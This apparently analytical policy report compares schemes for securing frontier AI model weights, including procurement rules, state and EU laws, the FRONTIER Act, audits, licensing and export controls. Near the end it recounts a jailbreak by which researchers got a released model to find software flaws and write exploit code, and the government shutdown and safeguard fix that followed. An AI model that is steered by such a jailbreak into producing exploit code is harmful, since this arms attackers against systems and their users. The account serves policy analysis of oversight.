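The most detailed design for AI comes from Mitch and colleagues, who sketch a scheme called SecureAI. The White House budget office would issue a policy, procurement officials would turn it into a standard contract clause, and an enlarged FedRAMP office would run it. The scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical government use | Security required of the developer |
|---|---|---|
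| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement, or data on critical infrastructure | SL4 |
| High | Intelligence analysis and military decisions with Secret or Top Secret data | SL5 |

The office would choose the tier, and the developer would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. An authorisation might last two years, during which the developer would scan for weaknesses, report incidents and undergo reassessment after major changes to the model. If the developer failed to fix a problem, the office could suspend or revoke the authorisation and warn other agencies. Unlike FedRAMP, the scheme explicitly addresses compromise of a model during development, so it would cover the developer's own systems.

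Mitch and colleagues rate SecureAI medium on security, likely compliance and burden. They worry mainly that demanding terms would drive developers away, or that developers would seek only the lowest tier. A more immediate problem is that the top tier requires SL5, which no developer is known to have reached across its systems. Applied strictly, this requirement would bar every frontier model from intelligence work, including work that such models already do. Officials would probably grant exceptions, but if every developer received one, none would have a reason to improve. Requiring SL3 at first and higher levels by fixed dates seems more likely to work.

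OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, also proposes using the government's buying power. Agencies would stop using frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had passed a recognised safety evaluation, and would stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover a system as deployed, with its safeguards, and would mostly concern what the system might do. The blueprint makes protecting unreleased weights a separate legal duty rather than a condition of government sales, so a developer with poor protection against theft could still meet the purchasing requirements. Agencies could easily fix this by requiring, before they buy, the periodic outside assessments that the blueprint also calls for, which cover model security.

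Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that such a test could work yet because it relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist. Her comments appear in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint with the same title. She also questions whether to use private assessors at all. FedRAMP needs them because it has too many vendors for officials to check, but there are about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner, and the developer would not be paying them. This objection also applies to SecureAI, and the performance of the payment-card scanners makes it a strong one, though the government would have to hire scarce experts at public-sector pay.

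In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into its contracting rules. The framework must cover risks including insiders, tampering and theft. How much this helps depends on whether the contract terms also cover the systems where the developer trained the model.

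A different proposal is for the state to pay for the defences. In an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), members of the RAND team behind the security levels call for a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. Their case for public money is partly that a developer would barely feel some of the harm from an attack. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness in a model and leave it unused until a war, without hurting the company's peacetime profits.

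The programme would begin with a feasibility study. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot data centres that run finished models but do not train them. Engineers could use these to test the technology, and the centres could take in a model found after training to need emergency protection. Later, the government would own full-scale sites and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department runs its laboratories. IFP expects these sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. Meanwhile, teams from the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials.

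IFP wants these tools to be ready but leaves open whether anyone must use them, so public funding alone does not make developers accountable. It would, however, give the state bargaining power, because an agency could offer space in a secure data centre only to developers that accept inspection of their other sites.

### How much federal money matters

All these schemes depend on developers wanting federal business enough to change how they work. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The table compares that maximum with each company's revenue at about the same time. The revenue figures come from the companies themselves, except xAI's, which Bloomberg reported.

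| Developer | Yearly revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualised, June 2025) | 2% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion (annualised, August 2025) | 4% |
| xAI | About $430 million (annualised, third quarter of 2025) | 47% |

These shares are rough estimates. A ceiling is the most a contract could pay over its life, so a year's income from it may be far lower. But the table leaves out other federal sales, which for Google include cloud services. Civilian agencies added almost no revenue in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic offered them chatbots for $1 per agency for a year.

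For OpenAI and Anthropic, losing this contract would have hurt about as much as a slow week or two of sales. Their revenue has since grown several times over, so the same sum would matter even less now. The threat looked serious only for xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. SpaceX's rocket business depends heavily on NASA and the military, so the government may now have more influence over xAI than the table implies. Meta, by contrast, earns nearly all its money from advertising and could give up federal customers with little effect on its revenue. A developer that sells nothing to the government has no duty under this approach, however dangerous its models are.

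The government has more power over a supplier than its direct payments suggest. Thousands of companies sell to the Pentagon, and if it tells them to stop using a supplier, that supplier loses far more than its own contract, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not how well Anthropic guarded its weights. The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, wanted it available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused to allow two such uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks failed in February 2026, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

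The courts have split. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the President's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

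The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. It held that this Act, unlike the law in the San Francisco case, does not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

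The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, but the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm suggests that, by that logic, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills might also count as a risk.

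Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with San Francisco. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation stands, and some contractors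 may have to identify and report their use of Anthropic's products on government work and stop it if told to.

The case is mixed evidence of the government's leverage. When the talks failed in February, Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, so the contract's $200 million ceiling equalled about 1.4 per cent of that. Anthropic gave up the contract and kept its two restrictions. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that investors still put in $81.3 billion when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Even the harshest use of contract power so far has not made this developer give way, although it would probably resist a demand for better security less than one that conflicted with its principles.

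The case may also make developers warier of security conditions. A company that made the large investment SL4 requires to win federal work could now lose that work over an unrelated dispute. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling discourages safeguards, because any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. The Pentagon's defenders can fairly answer that a military should not have to rely on a tool whose maker may object during an operation, but refusing to buy a product is a much milder step than telling other companies to stop using it.

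A security scheme could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for exclusion to security failures and allowing an appeal to someone independent of the buyer. SecureAI provides only some of this protection. Its authorisations depend on a written standard, but disputes would go to a steering board of officials from the agencies that use the models, including the Pentagon.

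## The case for binding security standards and independent audits

Contract terms bind only developers that want federal customers, whereas a law can bind every developer of a dangerous model. Supporters of a common legal standard think it would help even developers that already want good security, because less careful rivals would no longer have an advantage over them. Mitch and colleagues draw this argument from other industries. Common requirements weaken the competitive reasons to neglect security, as long as firms trust that their peers must also meet them.

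Outside audits can give competitors and the public reason to trust a developer's security. The developer cannot safely show them its defences, because a detailed description would help an attacker, but it can show an auditor who keeps the details secret and reports only whether the defences are good enough.

The argument is weaker when applied to international competition. American rules would not slow a Chinese developer, so a strict standard could reduce American companies' lead, though theft could reduce it too.

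### Laws already passed

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed binding rules for frontier developers. Most of these rules apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed security duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025.

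| Law | Companies covered | Security duty | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
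| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same | Publish and follow a similar framework | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Those that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

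SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer choose them. A company that promises little can comply easily. Any developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would still have allowed Anthropic to narrow its insider standard eight days before that standard first applied.

SB 53 is also weak on theft. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

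Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to the California and New York laws but adds annual audits from 2028. Early versions of California's SB 53 also required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill.

The European law requires developers to achieve "adequate" security, and a code of practice partly defines that word. A developer that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which makes the minimum similar to SL3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

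The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent requests about security practices. It can fine companies that give misleading answers, evaluate models itself, and order developers to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It could fine Alphabet three per cent of its revenue, or about $10.5 billion based on 2024 figures, which is some 10,000 times California's maximum for one violation. But many of the weights are in American data centres, where European officials would find it hard to inspect anything without the developer's cooperation.

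### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would keep the published frameworks of the state laws but let a regulator set minimum requirements for them, and it would add two kinds of outside check.

The duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and over the past three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the dollar thresholds are $5 billion earned and $10 billion spent.

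Each large developer would first publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The bill does not specify a security level. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements and would then review them at least once a year. The bill's effect depends largely on these requirements, which could be as specific as RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or as general as a paragraph of principles. The security clause does not cover algorithmic insights, so a developer might satisfy it while leaving its research secrets exposed.

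An outside auditor would check every year whether the company follows its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that response is adequate.

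The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an odd test for security. That risk includes harm that results from how a developer stores the model, so weak protection of weights should count against the model. But a very useful model could pass with weak protection that would cause a less useful model to fail, even though both would be equally easy to steal. The bill would fine a company that refuses the verifier access or fails to respond to its report, but it sets no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The regulations would have to specify when a company must follow that advice.

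The reporting rule is much stronger than California's. It treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. This would give officials time to warn likely victims or look for the thief. But the rule works only if the developer notices the theft, and it may not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

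A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. One violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million. That would hurt a smaller developer, but it is only about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use, and could make the suspension depend on specified security measures. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. (Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, as they would under some stricter bills.)

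### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers, but a developer and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a developer it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out.

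These rules stop a developer from paying directly for a good result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This may attract more firms, but it leaves the threat of losing their licence as their main reason to be strict.

There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are hired and supervised affects how honestly they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who routinely reported that dirty plants met the limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid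 them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Security is harder to remeasure than chimney smoke, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But with so few frontier developers, the Commerce Department could easily assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on the industry.

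California legislators proposed two other arrangements in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself in some civil suits, which would give companies a reason to seek it, but also to pick the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to find, but only after someone had noticed a bad audit.

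### Two other designs

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms, which Politico first reported. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found a listed imminent risk, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

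Anthropic's draft is similar to the FRONTIER Act but gives the government narrower power. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue the order and leave the developer to challenge it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. None of the draft's reported terms deals with protecting model weights from theft, so it may do little to keep sensitive technology secure.

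Mitch and colleagues' model for a government-enforced standard, SAFE-AI, is the most demanding of the three. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI centre into a regulator with its own inspectors. Every covered developer would have to adopt a basic set of prescribed controls, roughly equivalent to SL3. Developers of the largest models would also have to achieve certain outcomes, such as keeping the agents of capable states away from the weights, but could choose their own methods.

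Government inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare each company's security plan with what it does. Teams from the National Security Agency or the federal cybersecurity agency would try to break in. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send security data every quarter, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection. Using government inspectors largely avoids the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit, but the government would have to recruit people who can assess a frontier developer's systems.

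A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, for example 30 days for a critical flaw or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for minor failures. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until the developer fixed the problem. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue such as 2 per cent. For Alphabet, that would have been about $7 billion in 2024, a far more serious threat than the FRONTIER Act's daily fine.

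### How binding regimes have worked elsewhere

The American electricity grid is a good example of what legal force adds to industry standards. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a council that wrote voluntary reliability rules. In August 2003 a larger blackout hit about 50 million people. Investigators found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio company at the centre of it, had broken several of the rules. In 2005 Congress made compliance compulsory. The industry body still writes the standards, but a federal commission approves and enforces them.

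The grid's binding cybersecurity standards are better than a voluntary system but far from perfect. A 2019 review by government auditors found that they did not fully cover recognised best practice, perhaps because the industry drafts them. In the same year, the industry body fined one large utility $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards, so the rules were enforced but had not kept the company from repeatedly breaking them.

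The programme for chemical plants had different weaknesses. It covered sites that held dangerous quantities of certain chemicals, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites. The government set 18 goals, including deterring theft and securing computer systems, and officials helped each plant write a plan to meet them. This flexibility was sensible, because a fence may suit a factory while a university laboratory may be better protected by controlling who enters the building. But the programme's cybersecurity guidance became outdated, and it lost its legal authority when Congress failed to renew it. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of its requirements would help keep them current, and permanent authority would prevent a similar lapse.

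The federal rules on health records show that a law achieves little without enough people to enforce it. The rules cover more than a million organisations, but the office that enforces them has been shrinking and at one point had only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. In the early years it relied mostly on organisations' own assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2024 an official review found that the office's audits were still too narrow to show how well organisations protected electronic records.

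An AI regulator would have to watch only a few companies, so a staff of that size could inspect each of them thoroughly every year. But its inspectors would need rarer skills, and their opponents would include foreign intelligence services.

A common objection to all such regimes is that companies learn to satisfy a checklist and stop thinking about attackers. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they have completed the prescribed steps. But a security manager who worked under the rules for classified information said that clear instructions were easier to understand and follow. Both can be right, because measures such as multifactor authentication hardly vary between companies and are easy to check against a fixed rule, while defences against a state have to change as its methods change. Simulated attacks are probably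 the best safeguard against box-ticking, since a company can meet every written requirement and still fail such a test. SAFE-AI explicitly includes simulated attacks, while the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of methods largely to its verifiers and the officials who license them.

### Small firms, and whether to regulate models or companies

Security rules can be hard on small businesses. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told the government that its rules for defence contractors kept them out of the market, and small medical practices struggled to complete the risk assessments that health rules require. If an AI law did the same, it would shield the largest developers from competition while also protecting their technology from theft.

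SAFE-AI is vulnerable to this objection. Mitch and colleagues say it would apply only to developers of high-risk models, but their illustrative tiers have no lower limit. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations would still have to register them and adopt the basic controls, although they could certify their own compliance. The middle tier, with yearly audits, would start at 10²³ operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020. If applied literally, these tiers would burden many small companies and universities whose models few people would want to steal.

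*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating each model that passes a compute threshold. The rules might apply to companies whose total spending on AI research and development reaches a set amount, such as $1 billion a year. Start-ups and universities spend far less than that, so they would be exempt without having to prove that their models are harmless.

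Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer after training, and can use a large model to train a capable small one. Many risks also come from a company's conduct, such as how it protects its research secrets and how it uses models internally before outsiders have seen them, rather than from the features of one model.

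The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is especially strong for security. The same employees, networks and buildings usually serve all of a developer's models, so an attacker who gets into the network could reach models other than the one that triggered the law. A duty on the company can also cover algorithmic insights, which may not belong to any particular model. The main risk is that a spending threshold misses a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one built cheaply with techniques that larger companies discovered.

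The FRONTIER Act's main security duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute threshold and the spending threshold. This protects small firms well, but it may exempt too many developers in future, because the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, as it did on average from 2012 to 2023, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years. The law would no longer cover it, even if it were just as dangerous.

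### Federal law and the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. The bill would exempt general laws, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules.

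Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a December debate that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for small businesses. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Schruers's examples included conflicting rules on age checks. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

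These arguments are weak when applied to frontier security. The California and New York laws exempt small companies and are so similar that one framework could satisfy most of both. The harm from overriding them depends on what replaces them. The FRONTIER Act's audits and reporting rule would be stronger than California's law, but a later Congress or a reluctant under secretary could weaken the federal standard while states were still barred from acting. States can also be stopped in other ways. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

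On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. The current bill lapses in January unless it has passed, and her party will control both chambers from then.

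By late November Trahan had not released the new text. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits that would also leave room for stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A federal minimum would leave Illinois's audits in force if they proved stricter than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that it would also create a dispute about who decides which of two laws is "more protective".

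### RAND's comparison of the four approaches

Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, and lowest for limiting the burden on industry. In the last column of the table, "high" means a small burden.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps burden small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
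| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements based mainly on each design's legal power and coverage, so the top rating assumes the regime works as intended. A regulator with all of SAFE-AI's powers but the health-records office's staffing problems would probably deserve a much lower rating.

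## The case for licences to train, release or export

Under a binding standard, a developer can train a dangerous model first and answer for its security afterwards. Supporters of licensing think this is the wrong order, because stolen weights cannot be recalled and a fine after the theft does nothing for the people the thief goes on to harm. Under licensing, a developer has to show that its defences are good enough before it trains, releases or exports a model. If it cannot, it has to wait, even if the regulator hasn't caught it breaking a rule.

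Regulators can also take a licence away, which should worry a rich company more than a fine it can treat as a routine expense. In February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year, or about $38 million a day. If a tenth of those sales depended on one model, losing permission to offer it would reduce sales by $3.8 million a day. That is almost four times the FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily fine, and some customers might never come back.

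A government could require a licence to train a model, to release it or to export it. A licence to train is the most useful against theft, because the regulator can require defences to be ready before the weights exist. A licence to release comes rather late, because a finished model may sit on the developer's servers for months before the public sees it, and some internal models are never released. An export licence controls where a developer sends its weights and whom it shows them to, but thieves would ignore it.

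### Nuclear licensing, and what carries over

The usual model for these licences is nuclear power, because private companies run most American reactors for profit and one accident can harm people far beyond the plant. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that AI licences, like reactor licences, would have to require protective features, such as isolated networks and barriers that stop model weights from leaving.

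When the US government first let companies hold highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, it also relied on the profit motive to protect it. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed that companies would guard the uranium well because it was expensive and they would have to pay for any losses. In 1965 the commission found that a firm, NUMEC, could not account for roughly 200 pounds of it at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium, but investigators never established where it all went, and some suspected Israel. The commission then tightened its rules on how companies guard and count such material.

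Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has traditionally required a company to apply for one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. An AI regulator could likewise issue a permit to train a model and, after testing, a licence to use it. But a reactor changes little over decades, while a developer keeps training new models and rewriting its code. So one licence for the company's whole security system would probably work better than a new one for each model.

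The applicant must also submit a security plan that covers guards, barriers, staff vetting, the response to an attack and, since 2009, computer systems. Once the NRC approves the plan, the operator needs the NRC's permission for any change that would make it less effective. This step would work almost unchanged in AI licensing. It would also close a gap in California's law, because a developer like Anthropic would need a regulator's consent to narrow its standard for protecting against insiders.

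A plan must be able to defeat a specified attack, which the NRC calls the design basis threat. The exact numbers and weapons are secret, but the public rules describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may bring a vehicle bomb or mount a cyberattack, and may have help from an employee. RAND's attacker classes could define the equivalent threat for AI. But an AI rule would have to drop the nuclear exemption for attacks by foreign governments and other enemies of the United States, which operators can leave to the armed forces. From SL4 upwards, foreign governments are the main threat to weights, and the armed forces do not defend developers' networks.

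NRC inspectors then test the plan at least once every three years by having a mock attack force try to reach the equipment whose destruction could cause a meltdown. In the 1990s, inspectors found serious weaknesses in almost half of these exercises, even though the NRC had already approved the plants' plans. Mock attacks might work even better for AI. Power plants get weeks of notice, partly so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real assault, but a government team could probe a developer's network at any time and try to steal a dummy file as large as the model's weights.

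Finally, the NRC can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. Twenty years later, a guard at the same plant filmed colleagues asleep at work. That time the NRC let the plant keep running and fined its owner $65,000. A regulator with the power to close a business may still be reluctant to use it over a security lapse.

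Suspending a licence would also do less for AI security than for nuclear safety. Shutting down a reactor makes it much safer, but model weights are just as easy to steal after the developer loses permission to sell access to them. To reduce that risk, the regulator would have to order the developer to move the weights to isolated storage or delete them.

Counting, another nuclear safeguard, does not work for model weights. The two commercial plants that still process highly enriched uranium must regularly measure what they hold, and if any is missing, they know that something is wrong. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so a developer would have to record every access to the file and watch the data leaving its network.

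### Export controls on models

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. These conditions would not have applied to a developer's main copy at home, but no other American export rule has come as close to a security standard for weights.

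On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal did not come until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed model weights from the control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the replacement covers remote access to chips and servers but not models.

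In between, the department had found a quicker way to control a model: an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. A letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

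On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter, the Miami Herald reports. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

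The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

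Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such assessments. He added that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

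On the day of the order, Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the shutdown kept little from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they do not show whether it had earlier refused a reasonable request for a fix.

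On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

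By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government four other things:

- early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse
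- staff and computing power for joint research
- help with a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* points out that the department kept the power to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The episode is good evidence that losing permission to sell prompts a company to act. Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its two restrictions on use, yet within about two and a half weeks of losing permission to sell its best models, it built a new safeguard against a technique it considered minor. But the whole exchange concerned misuse of a running model. None of the four promises specifically requires Anthropic to protect its weights better, although the industry standard might eventually do so.

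### Whether using a model is an export

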